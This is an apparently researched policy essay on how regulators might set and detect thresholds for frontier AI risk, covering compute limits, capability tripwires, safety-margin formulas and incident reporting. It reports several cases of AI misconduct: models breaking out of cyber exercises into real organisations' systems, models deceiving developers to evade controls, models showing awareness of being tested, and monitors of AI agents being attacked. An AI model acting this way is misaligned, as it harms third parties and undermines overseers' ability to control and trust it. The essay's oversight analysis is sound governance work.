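Developers could also make a model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z, which might still be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. They propose that technical auditors read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks.

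Finally, Kaplan worries that a cap would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. Anthropic ran automated audits on four models that had entered the later stages of training together. The smallest scored 3.19 for misalignment and the largest scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan concedes that this evidence is preliminary, since the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested.

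Anthropic has an interest in this argument. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They support a perplexity limit, despite its gaps, as one part of a larger regime.

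According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other kinds of measurement: a general capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. A general score is harder to fake, because a developer that wants its model to look weaker must either make its product worse or lie. But it does not show whether a model can help with a particular weapon.

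The research measures directly address the risk from automated AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. Regulators would depend on the developer for this information, and the public might see little of it, as with METR's heavily redacted assessment in October.

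### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold refers to the dangerous ability itself. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such an ability a "tripwire" and sets out five criteria for choosing one:

- There is a plausible way for a widely available model with this ability to create a new risk for society.
- Reducing the risk could take difficult safeguards. If cheap ones are enough, developers can adopt them straight away.
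- Without those safeguards, there is a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test that developers could in principle run and use for decisions.
- The ability might appear relatively soon.

The damage criterion takes society's response into account. AI might make fraud much easier, for example, but banks could improve their defences after the first incidents and prevent most of the damage. The fourth criterion excludes much of the language in companies' early policies, such as OpenAI's reference to "meaningfully improved assistance" with making a weapon, which testers could interpret in many ways.

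Karnofsky's damage estimates were informal, and he expected further analysis to change the list. He thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some other risks, yet cyberattacks are the danger that many people now say has arrived. A regime that covered only the worst harms would have had no trigger for them.

Expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon is an example of a threat that can be turned into a test. A model could supply the expertise that most would-be attackers lack. Karnofsky considers trillions of dollars in damage plausible, based on estimates of the cost of COVID-19.

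His threshold is defined for a user with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise in the field. A model crosses it if its advice gives this person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could plausibly be catastrophic.

In principle, an experiment could settle the matter by giving one group of such people the model and another group only ordinary resources, such as textbooks and search engines. Since participants can't be asked to make real weapons, researchers can set similarly difficult laboratory tasks with harmless materials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar comparison in which novices simulate a core sequence of steps with and without a model.

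Karnofsky asks both whether people with the model succeed reasonably often and whether they do better than the control group. Neither measure is enough alone. If 1% of people succeed without the model and 2% with it, the model has doubled the success rate, but its users still nearly always fail. If 60% succeed either way, the task is easy but the model has added nothing.

Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers start with cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires. A model that fails one of these tests probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may still be unable to do the full task, which was Anthropic's difficulty in February 2026. Karnofsky argues that no practical test is harder than a limit eval, so if a model passes one, developers should assume there is a strong possibility that it has crossed the threshold.

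### Estimated risk and incidents

The danger a model poses depends only partly on its abilities. Karnofsky notes that tighter control over key materials could reduce the risk from biological weapons without any change to the model. A risk-based threshold accounts for such conditions and for the developer's safeguards.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals published in June, includes a threshold of this kind. Developers would regularly estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and independent evaluators would review the estimate. A government agency could seek remedies if either assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" from models in use. The framework does not give a probability that would count as significant.

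A numerical threshold would also be difficult to apply. Suppose an estimate multiplies the number of likely attackers, their chance of success and the damage from each success. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. Checking the estimate would be expensive too, since Anthropic would give evaluators unredacted reports, access to the most capable models and answers to their questions. Estimated risk is therefore more useful for deciding how strict a developer's duties should be than which developers to examine.

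Incidents are firmer evidence of danger, but they often come too late to prevent harm. Anthropic's framework lists four kinds of critical incident: theft or malicious alteration of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report an incident within 15 days. Theft and deception make better triggers than the other two because they can give warning before anyone is hurt.

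The list's loss-of-control category would cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face only if it had caused death or injury. A developer can also avoid reporting incidents by failing to notice them, as Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap illustrates. It is safer to use incidents to prompt a new assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends reviews after serious incidents as well as after major releases. A lack of reported incidents should not by itself delay stricter duties.

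### Distance from the best model

A relative threshold covers models close to the best available. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. One way to measure that gap is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The threshold rises as models improve, so lawmakers do not have to keep revising a number.

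A rule that covers only the leading models would apply to them even if they were harmless. Once models become dangerous, it would also stop covering a dangerous model when enough better ones appeared, although the older model could do as much harm as before.

A one-year gap also spans a wider range of ability when progress is faster. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, so a year now spans almost twice the range it did before. If progress stalled, last year's best score would be close to this year's, and the rule would cover very few systems.

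Lawmakers would also have to decide whether unreleased models count. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, while its best released model scored 179.4. Outsiders could check a standard based only on released models, but it may be well behind what companies already use privately.

### The two-stage design

Lawmakers can regulate in two stages. An easily calculated measure first decides which developers must test their models, and the test results then decide what those developers must do. The California report concludes that compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as this kind of initial filter.

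Anthropic's framework follows this design. It covers developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers must test for biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated research. The four invented developers below show how the filter works.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered? |
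|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| Start-up with rich investors | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $50 million | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Smaller start-up | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $100 million | $400 million | No |
| Established company with efficient methods | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | $2 billion | $3 billion | No |

The financial test exempts universities and small firms that could not easily pay for outside evaluators. Regulators can check revenue and spending from accounts, although a large technology company may have to decide how much of its income comes from AI. But these figures measure a company's size rather than the danger of its models. The California report considers generic thresholds based on the developer generally undesirable. Spending also becomes a less accurate measure as methods improve, because a company can build an equally capable model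 for less money.

Anthropic would require an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP in June 2026 would need 1.7 × 10^25 in June 2027, still above the compute threshold. The compute needed would fall below the threshold about three months later and reach 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP by June 2028. An annual review would therefore have to allow for the coming year's progress, even if the threshold still appeared to work.

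The framework suggests that lawmakers may eventually replace or supplement compute with a capability threshold. Using a capability threshold as the first stage is circular, because a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law required testing. A quick general benchmark could solve this if a low score exempted the developer from the expensive tests for weapons and loss of control.

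A first filter should let through as few dangerous models as possible, even if it catches many harmless ones. If a $2 million initial test would prevent a $10 billion disaster from a dangerous model, testing is worthwhile when the chance of that disaster exceeds one in 5,000. This argument supports wide initial coverage only if the test is cheap and harmless models leave the system quickly.

### Models below the first threshold

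The main objection to a two-stage design is that a dangerous model may never reach the second stage. The smaller start-up in the table is exempt even if its model could help to make a weapon. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to get frontier abilities while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can adapt a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has or use an unusually large amount of computing to run the model.

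Adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Regulators can partly address the risk from adapted models by testing the original model, before its developer releases the weights, with the kinds of changes a determined user might make. This doesn't help when a capable model's original developer was exempt from the rules.

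Heavy use of computing after training is harder for a trigger to capture. *Beyond Training* found that none of the compute-based regimes it compared attached duties to the computing used when a model runs. Suppose a model finds a working software attack in 5% of independent attempts and can check automatically whether each one works. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Training compute is the same whether the model makes one attempt or 50, so tests have to allow as many attempts as a serious attacker could make.

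A model trained on specialised biological data might be dangerous even though it is small and does badly on general benchmarks. A general threshold would not reliably catch it, wherever the threshold was set. Brundage and colleagues suggest using one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks, and covering any system that crosses at least one of them. A small biology model could then be tested for biological risks without being tested for every other danger.

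Adding more triggers would also lead to more unnecessary tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups might abandon products if they could not afford even a basic audit. As one remedy, they consider letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant rapid exemptions, which would require enough staff to decide quickly.

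## Setting the trigger early enough

Even a trigger that measures the right thing is useless if it goes off too late. Models keep improving while testers check a warning and developers build safeguards, so the trigger has to be set below the danger level, the level of ability at which serious harm becomes likely without new safeguards. The gap between the two is the safety margin.

### Deriving the safety margin

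The width of the margin depends on four numbers. Ability doubles every *d* months. Developers test their models every *T* months. Safeguards start working *L* months after the warning. Tests may understate a model's true ability by a factor of *e*.

In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger and nobody acts, although its true ability is already *e* times the trigger. *T* months pass before the next test reveals the problem, and another *L* months before the safeguards are ready. By then ability has grown by a factor of 2^((T + L)/d). The safeguards are in time only if ability is still no higher than the danger level, so:

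trigger = danger level / (e × 2^((T + L)/d))

Suppose ability doubles every four months, tests come every three months, the response takes five months and tests may understate ability by half (d = 4, T = 3, L = 5, e = 2). Three months between tests plus five months for the response allows up to eight months of growth, which multiplies ability by four. The possible test error doubles that to eight, so the trigger has to be set at one eighth of the danger level.

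Measured in months of growth, the margin between the trigger and the danger level must be T + L + d × log2(e), which here is 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 months. Cutting a month from the time between tests reduces the margin by one month, as does cutting a month from the response time. Eliminating the test error would reduce it by four months.

If the response requires a new statute and takes 24 months, the trigger falls to about 1/215 of the danger level, or 31 months of growth below it. A warning that early would be weak evidence of danger, because nearly every model that set it off would be harmless. Legislators who wait for a more convincing warning will finish too late. The legal powers therefore have to exist before the warning comes, so that *L* covers only the time needed to check the evidence and put safeguards in place.

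### Published growth rates

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI ability grows. Testers give models and skilled people the same large set of tasks, mostly in software, and time the people. They then estimate the task length, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, since models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

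In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to cyberattacks, but with a stricter standard of 80% success. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. For METR's software tasks since late 2024, AISI calculated 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Claude Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

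The table puts these doubling times into the formula, still with tests every three months and a test error of two.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Trigger with a 5-month response | Trigger with a 24-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, November 2025 (AISI) | 8 months | 1/4 | 1/21 |
| Cyberattack, Lyptus (The Decoder) | 5.7 months | 1/5.3 | 1/53 |
| Cyberattack, February 2026 (AISI) | 4.7 months | 1/6.5 | 1/107 |
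| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 1/7.5 | 1/172 |

The highest trigger is about twice the lowest if a government takes five months to respond, and about eight times the lowest if it takes 24. A slow government therefore also has to know the growth rate much more precisely.

An outdated growth rate can eliminate the safety margin. A regulator who relied on AISI's November figure would have set the trigger at one quarter of the danger level. If ability was in fact doubling every 4.7 months, a model that scored just below the trigger on one test could reach the danger level 4.7 months later, and the safeguards would arrive 3.3 months after that.

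### Why task length is a rough stand-in for danger

Suppose serious danger began when models could do software tasks that take an expert 100 hours, and the length of task they could do doubled every four months. If the response took five months, the trigger would have to be set at 12.5 hours. If it took 24 months, the trigger would have to be set at 28 minutes, which GPT-5 had already passed. Testers could measure 12.5 hours more reliably than 100, since METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

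Nobody has shown that danger begins at any particular task length. AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and its larger exercises simulate small company networks with no defenders. Biological weapons have no comparable scale, because much of the difficulty of making them lies in laboratory work.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the danger level were 16 minutes, a trigger set at one eighth of it would be 2 minutes, and a small improvement could take a model from the trigger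 to the danger level.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compared extrapolated time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. It found that the extrapolations at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of growth at the four-month rate. If a danger depends on messy work, a trigger based on benchmarks could go off far too early.

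This objection applies more to some risks than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), so benchmark scores may overstate how much research AI can do alone. Benchmarks are probably a better guide to how well AI can break into computers, which is easier to check because an attack either works or fails.

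The test error *e* is also hard to estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is already more than the factor of two in the worked example, and it doesn't include any error from testers failing to bring out everything a model can do.

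### When growth speeds up

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays the same until the safeguards are ready. Forecasters have recently made errors by assuming this. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecasts much too conservative. She did not take the new figure literally, because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

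Automated AI research could shorten the doubling time further. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that progress over the previous year had been about twice as fast as in the year before. Anthropic's safety policy, in effect since July 2026, sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, provided that AI plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks the evidence shows that it already has.

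*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If a four-month doubling time shortened by a factor of 1.3, the trigger would move from one eighth of the danger level to 1/12. A factor of 2 would move it to 1/32, and a factor of 3 to 1/128. Measured doubling times may already reflect some of the acceleration, so these figures could overstate the change. They still show why a regulator should use the fastest plausible growth rate instead of the average one.

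Tying a trigger to a forecast date is no safer than tying it to a growth rate. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the AI Futures Project who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group uses the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all expected this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A forecast that can move by a year in three months is a poor basis for a fixed deadline, but it is a good reason to test more often.

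### Margins that developers and regulators have used

Companies have mostly set margins through the intervals between tests. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully tested model, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Effective compute counts both the computing used in training and improvements in efficiency. Ideally, staff would finish the tests and make a decision within about a month.

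Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that never used more computing would reach the fourfold mark in about nine months. An ability that doubled every four months would grow 2.8 times in the six months allowed by the other condition. Anthropic also asked staff to forecast how test scores would change before the next round, and to allow for improvements that a customer or thief might make. If a model was barely below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until safeguards were ready.

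For automated research, Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint, which a model would reach when it could carry out a wide range of software tasks taking two to eight hours. Anthropic would then start testing for the more serious thresholds, and it aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by that point. The company has since replaced this version of the policy, so the intervals and the checkpoint no longer bind it.

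Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Early-warning tests would leave a buffer before a model reached a critical level of ability. The 2025 revision dropped the fixed intervals but kept the early warnings, with an "alert threshold" that shows when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. This is the same idea as the formula, although the company did not publish a general rule for the size of the buffer.

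The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds forecasting. Developers who sign it define tiers of risk by measurable abilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They must also estimate when they might develop models beyond the highest tier, and run lighter tests at "trigger points" such as stages of training or increases in computing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Signing the Code, which is still in force, is voluntary, but developers of covered models who don't sign must show in another way that they meet the binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

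A forecast helps only if someone uses it, so the Code would be stronger if developers had to compare how soon they expect to reach the next tier with how long their safeguards will take to prepare. If safeguards take five months and a developer expects to reach the next tier in four, an authority can demand action before any test result comes in.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines" and "red lines" for AI in July 2025. Approaching a yellow line calls for extra protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or release. The framework is voluntary for now, but Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to maintain policies like it.

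The danger level from which these margins are measured is often vague, which weakens them all. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They call for safety margins because dangerous abilities may arise unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A company can't set a trigger at one eighth of a danger level that it hasn't defined.

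The danger level may also be set too high. *Responsible Scaling*, a review of Anthropic's original policy by the research institute IAPS, compared the policy with risk limits in other industries. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the maximum tolerable frequency in those industries ranged from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years. IAPS thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that. If a developer sets the danger level four times too high, the error uses up two doublings, or eight of the 12 months in the first example.

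### False alarms and missed alarms

A wider margin produces more false alarms, in which strict rules take effect for a harmless model, but fewer cases in which the rules fail to cover a dangerous one. The right margin depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

In the earlier comparison of policies, a rule costs 10 and prevents damage of 100. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the rule prevents damage of 100 × *p* on average, so adopting it is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 10%. A false alarm wastes 10, while a missed alarm loses 90, the damage minus the cost of the rule that would have prevented it. Society would therefore break even with nine false alarms for every disaster prevented.

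More generally, acting is worthwhile when *p* exceeds the cost of the rule divided by the damage it would prevent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Probability above which acting pays |
|---|---|
| Rule costs 10 and prevents damage of 100 | 10% |
| Rule costs 20 | 20% |
| Rule costs 1 | 1% |
| Damage is 50 | 20% |
| Damage is 1,000 | 1% |
| Rule prevents only half the damage | 20% |

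People who disagree about a trigger may therefore agree about the evidence. Someone who thinks a rule would cost 20 should wait for a probability twice as high as someone who thinks it would cost 10.

An unreliable test can still be good enough to act on. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. A flagged model then has only a 19% chance of being dangerous, but acting on the flag is still worthwhile. If only 1% of new models are dangerous, a flagged model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, which is too low to justify a rule that costs 10 but easily justifies a follow-up test that costs 1.

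Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic openly accepted false alarms. If its staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that this could last for "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. Such a rule suits a risk that could do very high damage and whose safeguards are moderately burdensome. It could easily do more harm than good if it triggered a long ban on a useful medical model.

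False alarms may also do harm that these figures leave out. After several expensive warnings about harmless models, politicians and companies may not believe the next one. A regulator can reduce this danger by publishing in advance how often it expects to be wrong, and by lifting the stricter duties quickly when further tests clear a model.

### If abilities jump

The most difficult objection is that abilities may not grow steadily. If a model can go from harmless to dangerous between one test and the next, even a trigger set at 1/215 of the danger level may give no warning.

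There is good evidence that growth has usually been gradual. METR found that a constant doubling rate fitted time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots upwards. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed a year in which developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by then, but *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported faster progress without very large jumps. Before Mythos Preview, AISI's cyber trend did not depend on any one model either, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

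The evidence since then is less reassuring. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On December 1, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

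Some of these jumps may come from how people measure success. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step independently, it will finish the whole attack about 3% of the time. Raising the chance per step to 97% raises the overall success rate to 38%. A test that records only complete attacks would show a sudden leap, while a count of completed steps would show steady improvement. Regulators can therefore see some jumps coming by tracking completed steps, as AISI does. The danger to victims still rises suddenly, though, because a real attacker also gains suddenly from being able to finish.

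Models can also improve after training, for example when they are allowed to use more tokens. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. In its larger exercises it allowed up to 100 million, and performance would probably have kept improving beyond that. GPT-5.5 failed one of AISI's six longest tasks under the lower limit and solved it on every attempt without the limit. Better prompts and tools can have similar effects. A regulator can allow for these gains by increasing *e*. If later improvements might double a model's ability, *e* rises from 2 to 4 and the trigger moves from 1/8 to 1/16. Developers also need to retest models already in use.

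No finite margin can cover every possible jump, so the objection is right if the margin is the only protection. But the formula assumes that the danger keeps growing while people respond. If a developer must test every new model before release and hold back any that crosses the trigger, the public is not exposed to that model while safeguards are being prepared. A jump then delays the model's release instead of causing a disaster, provided that the test detects the jump and the developer obeys the rule.

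Holding back a release protects less against theft, loss of control or automated research, because these can do harm while a model is still inside the company. To address these risks, developers have to test during training, often enough to notice even a large jump in capability soon after it happens. The power to order a halt must already exist by then, because a jump leaves no time to pass a law.

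## Finding out whether a threshold has been crossed

A trigger is useless unless someone notices that a model has reached it. Developers can look for dangerous abilities during training, before their own staff use a model, and before and after its release. Incident reports, whistleblowers and regular risk reports can reveal problems that nobody designed a test to find.

### Tests from training to release

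Tests during training give the earliest warning. Testers examine checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, so the developer can stop the run or tighten security before there is a finished model to steal. After a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. But later training adds abilities, so tests of a checkpoint may miss some that the finished model will have.

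Testing models before staff use them covers models that the public may never see. In a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that models can be dangerous before release, so testing them only when they are about to be released does not adequately manage the risk. Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A law that required tests only before release would not apply to Model 2. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes how the company reviews models before using them internally.

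Testing before release is the last chance to check a model while the developer can still withhold it. It also lets testers examine the finished product with the safeguards that customers will encounter. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR could not establish a limit, because a test that is too easy shows only that a model is at least that good. METR still judged, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

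Monitoring after release shows what people do with a model, including misuse that no tester thought of. It can also show when users have made a model more capable by giving it new tools. But a developer can monitor only the traffic on its own servers, so it learns little about copies of a model whose weights are public.

Monitoring systems need testing too. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to watch AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI later that year also found new ones.

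### Incidents, whistleblowers and risk reports

Incident reports can reveal behaviour that a test was not meant to measure. Britain's AISI was testing how well Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its usual practice then but no longer is. A score for hacking ability alone would not have shown whether the model would stay within its instructions.

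Somebody has to find an incident before anyone can report it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some records. Staff came across the missed records in August while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found nothing else as serious.

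The fourth case therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, and it was found because the company was preparing its records for an outsider. A legal deadline for reporting would not have helped, since nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude is also risky, although nobody could read 481 million records by hand. METR has warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour.

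Whistleblowers can expose what a company knows but has not made public, such as a skipped test or an unwelcome result. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it conceded that the true speedup might plausibly be above a factor of 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If no outsider had read that version, only an employee could have revealed the difference. But employees can't report a danger that nobody in the company has noticed, and each may see only part of the evidence.

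Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with some redactions, that brings the separate pieces of evidence together and explains how its models' abilities, the possible threats and its safeguards relate. These reports can expose failures that no capability evaluation would find, such as faults in the safeguards. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters against biological weapons. The Next Web reported that the gap lasted until April 2026 and affected 133 million chats with contractors.

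Risk reports can also be too slow for urgent findings, which need a faster route. Anthropic published this one on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. If the next report came six months later with the same delay, the public wouldn't read about something that happened on 16 July until mid-February, seven months later.

### The biological weapons case

Even when people use all these methods properly, they may be unable to show whether a risk is low or high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The best-documented example is its own assessment of biological weapons risk from its models.

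In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for some of its models. They were mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons, and they included classifiers that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic acted as a precaution because it could no longer show that the risk was low, though it had not shown that its models could help someone make such weapons.

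More than nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic still could not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial but described the results as ambiguous. It did not name the trial, which was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. That paper came out the same month, and its trial is the largest of its kind. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped to found, was one of the trial's funders.

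Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, while the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

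| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, completion of the three core tasks. The gap in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance. But the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

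The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a rough calculation, they would have needed about 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

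The study was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks. But participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so more skilled users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

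### Why slow studies lag behind

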